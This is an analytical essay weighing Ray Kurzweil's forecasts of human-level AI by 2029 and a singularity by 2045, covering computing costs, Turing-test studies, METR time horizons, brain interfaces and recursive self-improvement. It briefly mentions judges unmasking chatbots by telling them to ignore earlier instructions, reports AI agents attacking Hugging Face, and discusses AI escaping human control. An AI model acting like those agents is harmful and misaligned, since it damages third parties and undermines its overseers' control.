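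In *Postscript Re: Ray Kurzweil*, the computer scientist Jaron Lanier (2000) had already asked whether such trends were a game of connect-the-dots with arbitrarily chosen milestones. Kurzweil replied to this kind of objection in 2005 by plotting milestones from fifteen lists, including those of the Encyclopaedia Britannica, the American Museum of Natural History and the astronomer Carl Sagan. The points scattered more widely but followed the same line. He also used the work of the physicist Theodore Modis, who had grouped the events on these lists into 28 milestones.

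Modis himself became one of the chart's sharpest critics. In *The Singularity Myth* (2005), he accused Kurzweil of failing to verify data or estimate uncertainties. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (2012), he listed the faults of his own collection. Only twelve of the fifteen lists were independent. One had arrived without dates, which he added, and another consisted of his own guesses. One source was a class assignment that a biology professor had posted online.

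Even fifteen independent lists would share a bias, because people living today wrote all of them. Jürgen Schmidhuber, in *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History*, noted that the gaps between notable events seem to shrink towards zero within a few decades, and wondered whether this was a by-product of how people remember. In *2006: Celebrating 75 Years of AI* (2007), he suggested that people may give equal space in memory, and in history books, to ever longer stretches of the past. If an author picks one event from 1,000 years ago, one from 500, one from 250, and so on, the gap to the next event is always half the distance to the present, so the points form a straight line whether or not anything sped up. The blog post *Special Present fallacy explains accelerating paradigms shifts* (2006) makes the same argument about Modis's data, and attributes the real acceleration of the last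 two thousand years to population growth.

Scientific American's *Singularity Schtick* mentions the physicist Jonathan Huebner, who counted differently and concluded that the rate of innovation peaked in 1873 or 1916, depending on the measure. Huebner is no more believable than Kurzweil, according to the article. Some acceleration is real, since human life has surely changed more in the past ten thousand years than in the ten thousand before them. The chart cannot show how much, because selective memory would produce the same line.

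Kevin Drum complained instead, in Washington Monthly's *The Singularity* (2005), that the chart stopped about thirty years before the book came out. He extended the line to 2005 and found that major inventions should have been arriving about a week apart. Kevin Kelly took this further in The Technium's *The Singularity Is Always Near*, arguing that Benjamin Franklin could have drawn the same chart in 1800 and found a singularity in his own time.

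In *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, Kurzweil (2006) called Drum's extension invalid because a logarithmic scale of years before the present cannot show the future. He said that the chart shows only that change accelerated in the past, and that forecasts require ordinary calendar time on the horizontal axis and a check that the method will not reach its limits. He agreed with Kelly that an exponential looks the same at every point, but pointed out that its effects differ. When the early internet grew from 10,000 computers to 80,000, only a few thousand scientists cared, but later growth from 10 million to 80 million changed society.

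Kurzweil is right on both points, but the first reply weakens his case. If nobody may extend the line, the chart named "Countdown to Singularity" gives no evidence of when a singularity will come. The second reply shifts his argument to absolute levels of ability, such as the computing power of a brain, which the chart does not measure.

Modis tried to forecast from the milestones anyway. He assumed that they were all equally important, so that a shorter gap meant faster change, and fitted two curves. An exponential in the number of milestones predicted the next ones in 2009, 2015 and 2018, with a new one every six days by 2022. A logistic curve, the standard formula for an S-curve, predicted the next in 2033 and the one after in 2078. About ten years later, Modis reported in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* that none of the milestones predicted by the exponential had appeared,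 and took this as support for the S-curve.

Modis's test is weaker than it looks. In 2012 he saw no candidate for a milestone, but that same year a neural network won an image-recognition contest and set off the current boom in AI. A historian in 2050 might well count that as a milestone. Modis's exponential also differs from Kurzweil's. In Modis's version, the gaps between milestones shrink by the same factor each time, which amounts to hyperbolic growth in calendar time and would become infinite at a finite date, whereas Kurzweil's rate doubles every decade and stays finite.

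### Whether a successor arrives in time

Kurzweil's account of S-curves explains why people adopt a new method once it is ready, but not why one must be ready. For that he relies on the record in computing, where all four handovers from one technology to the next succeeded. This record has persuaded some people who doubt the rest of his thesis. John Quiggin's review, reposted as Crooked Timber's *Singularity review repost* (2012), discusses the view that chips had about three generations of progress left, enough for perhaps a hundredfold gain. It then cites Moore's remark that the industry had never planned more than two or three generations ahead. A short planning horizon is therefore not evidence that progress is about to end, and computing per dollar has grown far more than a hundredfold since 2005.

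Modis objects that chains of S-curves are themselves parts of larger S-curves. Chemists discovered the stable elements in four bursts and Italy built its railways in three waves, and in both cases the whole series levelled off. He also calculates that an S-curve falls 15% behind the matching exponential only once it has reached 13% of its total height. Before that, a process with a sevenfold gain left can look as if it will grow for ever. Cumulative US oil production fitted an exponential well for almost a century, until about 1951, and then fell behind it.

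According to Modis, Kurzweil replies that the exponential trends will slow, but only after the singularity. Modis has shown that past exponential growth cannot rule out an earlier slowdown, but he has not shown how to predict where growth will stop, and his own attempts went badly. He expected internet use to stop at 72% of Americans and, for the time being, at 33% of people outside the US and the European Union. More than nine in ten Americans now use it, as do more than two-thirds of people worldwide. He also thought the number of transistors on the most advanced chips would rise at most eightfold from its 2012 level. The most recent chip he cited, an Intel processor, had about 3 billion transistors, while Nvidia's H100, a different kind of processor released in 2022, has 80 billion.

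Progress in computing depends on demand as well as physics. The economist Arnold Kling describes an analysis by the researcher Ilkka Tuomi, who found that computing power had doubled closer to every three years than every eighteen months, and argued that it improved because people wanted it to. Over twenty years, doubling every three years gives about a hundredfold gain, while doubling every year gives a millionfold one. If Tuomi is right about the cause, a trend can also end because buyers no longer want more. Modis makes this point by saying that nobody now asks for faster cars or thinner pocket calculators. Computing has not reached that stage, since AI developers still want more of it than they can get.

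### Progress outside computing

Kurzweil wrote in 2001 that the law "applies to all of technology", and that information technologies merely let people measure it precisely. His best example from outside computing is the human genome. In 1990 biochemists had just spent a year transcribing one ten-thousandth of it, so many thought the rest would take a century or longer. The project finished slightly ahead of its fifteen-year schedule. He gives similar curves for data storage, wireless communication and the number of computers on the internet, and says that engineers were shrinking devices about 5.6-fold in each dimension every decade.

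Almost all of these are measures of information handling or miniaturisation. *Review of Kurzweil, The Singularity Is Near*, published on the forum LessWrong, suggests that he may have chosen favourable cases and criticises him for leaving out the many technologies that have broken his law, though it doesn't list them. Passenger transport is one such technology. Between 1830 and 1960, the fastest ordinary way to travel a long distance changed from the horse to the railway to the jet. The Boeing 707, which entered service in 1958, cruised about as fast as today's airliners. Concorde, which carried passengers at twice the speed of sound from 1976, was the kind of successor that Kurzweil's account of S-curves requires, but it was noisy and expensive to run, and its operators retired it in 2003 without a replacement.

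Whether science is accelerating is harder to judge. Lanier denied that fundamental intellectual achievement inevitably speeds up. According to AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near*, Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen argued that understanding the brain well enough to build human-level AI by 2045 would take a massive acceleration of science, which he thought unlikely. Cheap computing had been available for decades without obviously producing such an acceleration. In 2026 it did produce one in mathematics, where researchers can work entirely with information, but laboratory scientists still have to wait for cells to grow and patients to recover.

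In another of his anniversary essays, Kurzweil argues that information accounts for a growing share of the value of everything else, which is his answer to the charge that his law covers only information. The raw materials in a camera or a clock are worth a few pennies, and the rest of its value comes from the knowledge in its design. He expected that share to approach 100% by about 2030, when nanotechnology and AI would let people make almost any product by downloading the right software. If that happened, gains in information technology would spread to most manufactured goods. Faster travel would still be difficult, because even a perfectly designed aircraft has to push air out of the way, and the power this takes rises with roughly the cube of its speed.

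## Why Kurzweil expects human-level AI by 2029

Kurzweil's forecast of human-level AI by 2029 requires only enough cheap computing power to match a brain and software that makes good use of it, so it could come true even if other technologies, such as aircraft, stopped improving. His 2001 forecast of when the computing power would arrive was too optimistic, and AI developers found the software without copying the brain. Even so, 2029 looks more plausible now than when he chose it.

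### The computing power of a brain

Kurzweil's estimate for one brain multiplies the number of neurons by the connections each one has and the calculations per second in each connection, where he thinks most of the work happens:

10^11 × 10^3 × 200 = 2 × 10^16 cps

The last factor is the hardest to defend. Simulating a connection might take far more than 200 calculations a second if the details of its chemistry matter to thought, and far fewer if they don't. Kurzweil mentioned evidence for a lower total. Lloyd Watts had written software that reproduced part of the human hearing system, and such models seemed to need about 1,000 times less computation than the neurons they replaced. For the whole brain, that would give 2 × 10^13 cps. Joseph Carlsmith compared several methods of estimation in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020) and thought 10^15 was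 more likely than not to be enough.

Kurzweil argued that even an error of several powers of ten in his estimate of the brain's computation would shift his dates by only a few years. On his own curve, if the brain needed 1,000 times more computation than he estimated, that computation would cost $1,000 about nine years later, in 2032. The argument is weaker if growth is slower than his curve. At one doubling every sixteen months, the pace between his two *Singularity* books, the same error would delay the date by thirteen years.

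### What $1,000 buys

On Kurzweil's fitted curve, $1,000 buys about 10^16 calculations per second (cps) in 2023 and about 10^17 in 2026. For the years from 2000 onwards, he counted the kind of calculation that neural networks use. He assumed these would be at least 100 times cheaper than an ordinary processor's calculations, a difference equal to about six years of progress.

Kurzweil was right that chipmakers could make such calculations much more efficient. Nvidia's H100, a processor for AI, performs about 10^15 calculations a second on the 16-bit numbers that neural networks commonly use, about 15 times its rate for ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. Published speeds for AI chips already include this kind of gain, so multiplying them by his factor of 100 to defend the forecast would count it twice.

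Kurzweil gave a more recent figure of 135 billion cps per dollar for the latest hardware in Science Friday's *'The Singularity Is Nearer,' Says Futurist Ray Kurzweil* (2024). The table compares it with figures for two Nvidia chips at rough market prices.

| Hardware | cps per $1,000 | Kurzweil's curve for that year | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 in 2023, at $30,000, 16-bit numbers | 3.3 × 10^13 | 1.1 × 10^16 | about 330-fold |
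| Kurzweil's figure, 2024 | 1.35 × 10^14 | 2.3 × 10^16 | about 170-fold |
| B200 in 2025, at $40,000, 4-bit numbers | 2.3 × 10^14 | 5.0 × 10^16 | about 220-fold |

Adjusting for inflation since 2001 would shrink these gaps by slightly less than half. A $40,000 processor would have to be as fast as nearly 500 B200s to be on the curve in 2026. If computing per dollar keeps doubling every sixteen months from Kurzweil's 2024 figure, $1,000 will buy 2 × 10^16 calculations per second in about 2034, eleven years later than he predicted.

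Kurzweil's 2024 figures are not quite consistent. He said that a dollar bought 0.000007 cps in 1939 and that this had since increased 75-quadrillionfold, but an increase from 0.000007 to 135 billion is only about 19-quadrillionfold. If the larger multiple is correct, the latest chip delivers about 525 billion cps per dollar, and the shortfall in 2024 shrinks to 44-fold.

He nevertheless told Science Friday that he was "right on that track" for 2029. The trend he describes has changed since 2001, when it curved upwards on his logarithmic chart. In 2024 he called it "an absolutely straight line". He also said that human performance would take about a trillion cps. If he meant a trillion per dollar, the unit on his chart, then his target for 2029 is 10^15 cps per $1,000. Hardware will probably reach that target by 2029, but the target is a twentieth of his original brain estimate and about 1/1,200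 of what the 2001 curve gives for that year.

### Larger budgets and better methods

The amount of computing that $1,000 buys matters much less for building the first human-level AI than for giving everyone the equivalent of a brain, because a large company can buy more chips. Kurzweil estimated the capacity of one brain at 2 × 10^16 calculations a second and expected supercomputers to reach it by 2010. China's Tianhe-2 passed that figure in 2013. A data centre with 100,000 H100s, a size that AI companies reached in 2024, can in principle perform about 10^20 calculations a second, equal to some 5,000 brains by Kurzweil's estimate. The processors cost roughly $3 billion.

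By Kurzweil's measure, a brain performs 2 × 10^16 calculations per second, or about 1.3 × 10^25 over the twenty years it takes to reach adulthood. Meta reported using 3.8 × 10^25 calculations, about three times as many, to train Llama 3.1 405B, a language model it released in 2024. The model was well short of human-level AI, so matching the brain's raw computation was not enough, as Kurzweil had warned.

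Developers have also learned to do more with the same chips. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing trends, estimated in 2024 that the computation language models need to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to fourteen months. Five years at the eight-month rate has the same effect as a 180-fold improvement in hardware, which is about the size of the shortfall in the table. The comparison is loose because Epoch AI measured how well models predict text, not how closely they match a brain.

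Computing price-performance improved less than Kurzweil expected, but bigger budgets more than made up for the shortfall, and better methods brought further gains. If human-level AI arrives by 2029, it will therefore not confirm his hardware calculation. Kurzweil's law does include rising investment, but his date relied mainly on computing becoming cheaper, and his estimate for a $1,000 machine did not include the sums that companies went on to spend.

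### Where the software came from

Kurzweil suggested that, to copy the brain's design, researchers could slice a frozen brain into very thin layers and record every neuron and connection. By about 2030, they could also scan a living brain from inside by sending billions of nanobots through its capillaries. They would then work out what each region did and write programs that did the same, as Watts had for hearing. Kurzweil expected complete maps of a human brain, down to individual connections, to be possible in the 2020s.

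Neuroscientists are a long way from that. In 2024 they published a wiring diagram of a whole adult fruit fly brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has about 600,000 times as many.

Developers build large language models, the basis of today's leading AI systems, by training a network of simple artificial neurons to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text. They then train it further on human feedback and on problems with checkable answers. The models did not come from brain scans, and their networks borrow little from biology beyond the general idea of adjustable connections. In Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* (2025), the science historian Matthew Cobb says that nervous systems "aren't wired up like that at all".

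Kurzweil had described something close to this route. In a short passage of the 2001 essay, he proposed training massive neural networks to understand language. He wrote that computers would be able to read on their own by the 2010s, and that people could then have them read all the world's literature and gather more knowledge from the web. His date for when computers would read was a few years too early. But he presented this approach as one possibility among several and preferred to copy the brain.

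### The complexity brake

Paul Allen and the computer scientist Mark Greaves disputed the software premise in 2011. According to AI Impacts, they considered three routes to human-level AI: understanding the brain in detail, duplicating a brain without fully understanding it, or creating something equivalent from scratch. They thought all three were unlikely to succeed by 2045.

Allen and Greaves's main objection was what they called the complexity brake. Exponential progress needs each discovery to make the next one easier, but they saw the opposite in brain science. The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011) reproduces a passage in which they wrote that understanding the brain's structure "is getting harder as we learn more", because closer study keeps revealing more variation among neurons. Copying a brain from a scan would not avoid the problem, since even a perfect scan would show only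 how the parts connect, and a working copy also requires knowing how each part behaves. They thought the brake applied to AI research too, where they saw no sign of exponential improvement.

Kurzweil answered with an argument he had already made in 2001. Recording the full state of an adult brain would take thousands of trillions of bytes, but the genome that specifies a new one has only about a billion. Most of those are redundant, which leaves about 100 million bytes for the brain's initial design. He concluded that the design must be fairly simple, with patterns that repeat many times within each region, and that the rest of the detail comes from experience. Researchers would therefore need to discover these patterns rather than every connection.

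Fifteen years later, Allen and Greaves look right about neuroscience but wrong about AI. Nobody understands the brain in nearly the detail that their first two routes require. Their mistake was to apply the complexity brake to the third route as well. The brake slows people who must understand something before they can build it, and AI developers turned out not to need that understanding. They write a fairly short program that learns from data, and the result is a model whose inner workings they only partly understand.

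Kurzweil's reply has held up better than the plan it defended, since a language model can fairly be described as a simple design that becomes complex through learning. The code that defines Llama 3.1 405B is tiny compared with its 405 billion learned numbers, which fill about 800 billion bytes. But the genome argument shows only that a compact recipe for intelligence exists, not how to find one or how long the search will take, and a small file can still be very hard to decipher. AI Impacts made a related complaint about Allen's side, that purely qualitative claims about slow progress cannot establish whether researchers will reach a goal by a particular date. Neither side had a measure of software progress that could settle the question.

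### What 2029 is a date for

Kurzweil told Science Friday that he predicted in 1999 that by 2029 machines would both pass the Turing test and be able to do anything a human can do. He says the AI experts who met at Stanford to discuss the prediction mostly agreed that it would happen but expected it to take about a century.

Kurzweil's standard for human-level AI has become more demanding over time. On a podcast in October 2024, he agreed that he meant more than the level of a typical person. He said the machine will do whatever any human can do as well or better, as programs already do at the board game Go. This goes well beyond the usual meaning of human-level AI, since a person who met the standard would be a leading surgeon, novelist, mathematician and salesman at once.

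The same machine can meet one of these standards and fail another. A chatbot can pass for a bored student without being able to do a student's coursework, and a machine that proves theorems beyond any mathematician may fail a Turing test because its answers are too good to seem human. Anyone who judges Kurzweil's forecast in 2029 will first have to decide which standard he meant.

### The bet with Mitchell Kapor

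Mitchell Kapor, who founded the software company Lotus, made a written bet with Kurzweil that no machine would pass the Turing test by 2029. The Long Now Foundation, which promotes long-term thinking, administers the bet, and the winner chooses a charity to receive the money. *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014) gives the stake as $20,000.

Kurzweil (2002), in *A wager on the Turing test*, sets out the rules. A committee made up of Kurzweil, Kapor and a third member, or their stand-ins, picks three judges and three human competitors whom the judges do not know. In each trial, every judge interviews the computer and the three people by text message for two hours each, which makes 24 hours of interviews. All four may invent life stories. The computer has to meet two conditions:

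1. At least two of the three judges decide that it is human.
2. The judges also rank the four from least to most human, and the computer's median rank equals or beats that of at least two of the people.

The ranking makes the test harsh. Even if the judges could not tell the computer from the people at all, it would finish in the top half only about half the time, or somewhat more often with ties, so a perfect mimic could easily fail a trial by chance. A session includes at least three trials, but the general rules do not specify how to combine the results, so the committee would have to decide. Either man may call for a session before 2029 if he raises the money for it.

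Kurzweil has been strict about what counts as passing the Turing test. In 2014 the organisers of a contest in London announced that Eugene Goostman, a chatbot posing as a thirteen-year-old Ukrainian boy, had passed because it fooled a third of the judges in five-minute chats. Kurzweil chatted with the program, posted the transcript and said he was unimpressed. He expected many doubtful claims before a machine really passed. The organisers had relied on Alan Turing's remark that by about 2000 an average questioner would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine after five minutes. *Who are you?* (2026) points out that this was Turing's prediction, not his criterion for passing.

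Forecasters now favour Kurzweil. Barnett (2020) posted the bet on the forecasting site Metaculus as *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, and 525 forecasters have together given Kurzweil an 85% chance of winning. On a related Metaculus question, about a long Turing test with well-informed and hostile judges, the central estimate is May 2029, shortly before the bet's deadline, and the range runs to October 2033.

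### Turing tests that machines have passed

Machines have already passed a shorter test with Turing's original arrangement of one judge, one person and one machine. For *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) recruited 126 undergraduates and 158 paid online participants. Each participant played eight rounds, half of them as the judge. The judge exchanged text messages with a person and an AI system side by side for five minutes, then said which was the person. A system that judges pick as the person half the time is indistinguishable from a human in this setting.

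| | Kapor bet | Jones and Bergen |
|---|---|---|
| Interviews | two hours with each candidate | five minutes with both at once; fifteen in a later study |
| Judges | three people, whom a committee selects | students and online participants |
| Candidates | one computer, three people | one computer, one person |
| Passing | fool at least two judges and rank level with or above at least two of the people | judges do no better than chance |

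Over 1,023 games, judges picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 over the real person as the human 73% of the time. Llama 3.1 405B won 56% of its games, but only 45% against the undergraduates. Both models had instructions to play an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. Without that persona, they won only 36% and 38%. GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model that also had no persona, won 21%, while ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, won 23%.

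Most judges did not ask hard questions. They made small talk in 61% of games and mainly cited style and the flow of conversation as reasons for their verdicts. The few judges who typed nonsense or tried commands, such as telling the witness to ignore its earlier instructions, were the most successful. To make Kapor's side of the bet competitive, a committee could choose judges who know these tricks.

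It is uncertain whether judges could identify the machines in two hours. Longer games helped judges against Llama but gave them no clear advantage overall. Jones and Bergen then ran 396 fifteen-minute games, replacing GPT-4.5 with GPT-5. UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* reports that models could still pass as human at that length. Two hours is eight times as long, which is enough time for a model to contradict its invented life story, but the models in these studies are well behind those of late 2026.

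The transcripts still contain clues that people miss. In *Inverse Turing Bench*, Hager, Rathi and colleagues (2026) tested various detectors on 557 pairs of conversations from the five-minute study. GPTZero, a commercial tool that looks for statistical patterns typical of AI writing, identified the human in 89% of pairs, compared with 55% for the original judges. Claude Opus 4.6, a language model from Anthropic, scored 96% against models without a persona but only 59% against those with one. Kapor's judges could not use such tools, because the rules exclude anyone with computer-enhanced intelligence, even if the computer is external. An expert might still learn to spot some of the same clues, though, and would have much more text to examine.

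Passing the Turing test is also weaker evidence of intelligence than Turing had hoped. Benjamin Bergen, one of the two researchers, told UC San Diego that the test increasingly measures "humanlikeness". The models passed by making mistakes as a person would, and they needed a human to tell them what sort of person to imitate. GPT-4.5 therefore brings Kurzweil close to being right about conversation, but it is not an expert in every field.

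### How the date compares with current evidence

The evaluation organisation METR uses tests that are closer to useful work. It gives AI models tasks that skilled people have also attempted and records how long the people took. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long people take, that it completes with a 50% success rate. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the best public models have time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, most of them in software. The figure was about one hour in March 2025 and now doubles about every 3.6 months.

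If that pace continued, public models would reach 2,000 hours, roughly a working year, in autumn 2028, or in mid-2030 if doubling took seven months. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people need for each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. At the current pace, horizons grow by that factor in four or five months, so such an error would hardly affect a forecast for 2029.

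A bigger problem is that METR's tasks are neater than most work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons projected from METR's results with data from inside AI companies. At an 80% success rate, the projected horizons are 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal figures and 41 times longer than Google's. A constant 33-fold gap would delay each milestone by about eighteen months at METR's pace of growth, and Naam finds that the gap is growing. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) reports that in October the company's agents completed only 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours.

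Models also do worse on tasks whose answers can't be checked automatically. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff found none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at judging philosophical arguments. Developers can train a model on millions of problems with known answers, but it may take months to find out whether a choice about which research to pursue was a good one. This is the strongest reason to doubt that AI able to complete year-long software tasks in 2028 would be human-level, especially by Kurzweil's demanding definition.

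Some professional forecasters expect human-level AI sooner than Kurzweil does. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), the AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario "AI 2027", gives a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. The update's authors all think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slow AI development. Sentinel, another forecasting group, has moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028, according to Nextgov/FCW's *'I was seriously wrong'* (November 2026).

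Kurzweil's date of 2029 has gone from an outlier to a fairly cautious forecast among people who follow AI closely. Their agreement is not independent support for his reasoning, because they did not base their dates on the cost of matching the brain's computing power. The AI Futures Project relies mainly on an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one laboratory. If that effect is small, its forecast will move later, but Kurzweil could still be right about 2029 because his date does not depend on AI doing the research.

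## The step from human-level AI to a singularity in 2045

Kurzweil's second date, 2045, also comes from the falling price of computing. He expects people to spend the sixteen years after 2029 gradually joining their brains to machines. Writers who follow I. J. Good think human-level AI could far surpass people much sooner, by taking over the research that improves it. Kurzweil's arithmetic no longer supports his date. Whether AI could improve as quickly as Good's followers think depends on how fast the returns to AI research diminish, which nobody has measured well.

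### The arithmetic behind 2045

In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil compared the computing power the world would buy in one year with that of all human brains. He put one brain at 10^16 calculations per second (cps), half his 2001 figure, and rounded the population up to ten billion, which gives 10^26 cps for humanity. In a talk that Edge published in March 2001, he said that the human total would hardly change in fifty years and that machines would overtake it around 2030.

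He did not call the overtaking a singularity, because it would not yet expand human intelligence very much. By the mid-2040s, however, he expected $1,000 to buy 10^26 cps. If the world spent about $1 trillion a year on computing, it would buy a billion times that amount:

(10^12 ÷ 10^3) × 10^26 cps = 10^35 cps

Kurzweil predicted that the machines built in 2045 alone would have a billion times the capacity of all human brains. He considered this change profound enough to date the singularity to that year.

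On the curve Kurzweil fitted in 2001, $1,000 buys 10^26 cps only in about 2049, and real prices have fallen more slowly than the curve. If computing per dollar keeps doubling every sixteen months from his 2024 figure, $1,000 will buy about 7 × 10^18 cps in 2045. A trillion dollars will then buy about 70 times the capacity of all human brains, or less than 200 times including machines from earlier years. At that rate, the billionfold gain would arrive around 2077.

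The arithmetic doesn't require a billionfold gain, either. If Kurzweil had required a millionfold gain, his 2001 curve would have given a date seven years earlier. Calculations are also not the same as intelligence, as Llama 3.1 405B showed.

### Why he allows sixteen years

In his 2005 book, Kurzweil explained why human-level AI would not bring the singularity immediately. A machine that passes the Turing test, he wrote, is about as capable as an average educated person. A hundred such people from a shopping mall would not get far in improving human intelligence, though a hundred scientists and engineers might. He therefore expected machines to spend some years mastering expert skills before their growth became extraordinary.

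That reasoning made sense for the standard he used in 2005, but he now says that the AI of 2029 will match the best human in every field. Such a machine would already be as good as the best AI researchers. In a Guardian interview about his 2024 book, quoted in PC Gamer's *Google's AI visionary says we'll 'expand intelligence a millionfold by 2045'*, he said that top humans might stay ahead for a few years in a few skills, such as writing Oscar-winning screenplays. This exception explains only a short delay, and his examples don't include AI research.

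Most of the sixteen years must therefore go into changing people. In his 2001 talk, Kurzweil pointed out that machines can copy what they learn to one another, whereas he could not download his French to somebody else. He said people would gain the same ability from nonbiological intelligence placed throughout the brain, in billions of locations, and not from "one thin pipe" between a brain and a computer. In the Guardian interview, he expected brain-computer interfaces to lead eventually to nanobots. When people object that they don't want this, he answers that they once said the same about phones.

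Kurzweil expects that people who refuse to merge with AI will notice little. Machines would seem to them like devoted servants, and looking after these people would take a tiny part of the machines' mental effort. But he also told BBC Science Focus that 2045 is when "we no longer have control of AI". That is hard to reconcile with a merger in which the AI becomes part of its users, and it sounds much more like Vinge's singularity.

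### A billionfold, a millionfold and a thousandfold

Kurzweil has kept the year 2045 but has given very different figures for the gain. His billionfold figure from 2005 is for hardware, and compares the new computers of one year with all human brains. His millionfold figure from 2024 is for the intelligence of people after they merge with AI. In his 2001 talk he had applied the same factor to the hundred trillion connections in a brain, which are easier to count than intelligence. In January 2026 he predicted a thousandfold increase in human intelligence on the *Moonshots* podcast.

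A thousandfold gain is a million times smaller than a billionfold one. It is also smaller than the gain Kurzweil forecast in his 2024 book, where he expected the cloud link to multiply the capacity of a mind by thousands in the 2030s. But it is more believable, because at the sixteen-month pace, $1 trillion would buy a thousand times the capacity of all human brains by about 2050.

A PC Gamer writer found the millionfold claim too abstract to mean anything. That is a fair complaint about intelligence, which has no unit of measurement, so no one could check whether a person had become a million times smarter. Forecasters can measure the amount of computing, but it matters to Kurzweil's thesis only if people can connect their brains to it.

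### Brain interfaces and nanobots so far

Surgeons first put an implant from Neuralink, Elon Musk's brain-interface company, into a person in January 2024. Two years later, about twenty people had one. Each implant has 1,024 electrodes and lets paralysed users move a cursor by thinking about it. In 2024, researchers at the University of California, Davis, reported on a man who had almost lost the ability to speak because of motor neurone disease. With 256 electrodes, he could produce speech through a computer at about 32 words a minute, roughly a fifth of the speed of ordinary conversation, with up to 97% of the words correct.

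These devices are the thin pipe that Kurzweil ruled out. He puts the number of neurons in the brain at 100 billion, which means Neuralink's implant has one electrode for every 100 million neurons. Ian Stevenson and Konrad Kording found in 2011 that the number of neurons scientists could record at once had doubled about every seven years since the 1950s. To reach even one electrode per thousand neurons by 2045, engineers would have to double the number of electrodes about every fourteen months. Sending information into the brain is harder still. Kurzweil said in 2001 that a new generation of cochlear implants would offer a thousand points of frequency resolution, but current ones have about two dozen electrodes at most.

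Engineers have made less progress on nanobots. In 2025 a team in Pennsylvania and Michigan described swimming robots that carry their own computers and measure 200 by 300 by 50 micrometres. They are too large for brain capillaries, which are less than 10 micrometres wide. Deblina Sarkar's group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology came closer to Kurzweil's idea that year by attaching electronic devices about the size of a cell to immune cells and injecting them into mice. The immune cells carried the devices through the blood to an inflamed part of the brain, where the researchers used them to stimulate nearby neurons. This avoids surgery, as Kurzweil hoped, but the devices do not send thoughts to a computer or receive them from one.

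Human-level AI could speed up this work by designing better materials and decoding brain signals. It could do little to shorten safety trials, which have to follow patients for years, and healthy people will want stronger assurances than paralysed patients do before accepting an implant. A merger on this scale by 2045 has the least evidence of any step in Kurzweil's argument.

### Good's argument and Chalmers's version

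In a 2001 essay, Kurzweil imagined a thousand scientists, each a thousand times more intelligent than today's and thinking a thousand times faster. A year would be like a millennium to them, and they would use it to make themselves even more intelligent. Once they thought a million times faster, they would make a century of progress in an hour. Kurzweil assumed these scientists would be people with mostly nonbiological brains, but the reasoning applies equally well to AI.

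Good had made the argument about machines in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. Because such a machine would design machines better than people could, he concluded that the first one would be the last invention people ever need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

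Good moved quickly from better design to an explosion. The philosopher David Chalmers slowed the argument down in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010):

1. There will be human-level AI before long.
2. If there is human-level AI, there will be AI more intelligent than any human soon afterwards.
3. If there is AI more intelligent than any human, there will be superintelligence soon afterwards. Chalmers defines this as AI at least as far beyond the cleverest human as that human is beyond a mouse.
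4. Therefore there will be superintelligence before too long.

Chalmers adds "absent defeaters" to every line of his argument, meaning that a disaster or a deliberate decision could stop the process. He also defines "before long" as within centuries and "soon afterwards" as within decades, so his conclusion would be true even if Kurzweil's dates were far too early.

Going beyond human-level AI requires a method that people can extend. Chalmers notes that having children creates human-level intelligence, but getting better at having children would not create a superhuman mind. The method behind large language models can be extended, since developers have repeatedly improved the models with more computing, more data and better training. It would be odd if this stopped working exactly at the human level.

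The step to superintelligence is weaker. Chalmers assumes that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each machine is 10% more intelligent than its designer, a long enough series of machines can reach any level of intelligence. But if the first gain is 10% and each later gain is half the one before, the total gain is little more than 20%, however long the series. Chalmers says that opponents would do best to attack this assumption.

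Defeaters have already arisen in practice. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026), the company paused one kind of training for two weeks on the models it was preparing for release, after its agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028 but says it does not yet know how to reach full self-improvement safely.

### When self-improvement speeds up

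Economists and forecasters express the assumption about returns as a number, r, which is how many times software quality doubles for each doubling of cumulative research input. Software quality is how much useful work a given amount of computing can do, and cumulative research input is all the research done so far. If AI does all the research on AI software and the supply of chips stays fixed, doubling software quality also doubles the research workforce.

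Doubling software quality therefore requires cumulative input to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). Each doubling needs 2^(1/r) times as much new input as the last, but the workforce supplying it is twice as large, so it takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long. Progress speeds up if r is above 1 and continues but slows down if r is below 1, even if the research is fully automated.

The table assumes that the first doubling takes six months.

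| | r = 1.2 | r = 1 | r = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of each doubling compared with the last | 0.89 times | the same | 1.35 times |
| Fifth doubling | 3.8 months | 6 months | 20 months |
| Tenth doubling | 2.1 months | 6 months | 7.2 years |
| First 10 doublings together (1,000-fold) | 3.1 years | 5 years | 27 years |
| First 24 doublings together (17-million-fold) | 4.3 years | 12 years | 1,800 years |

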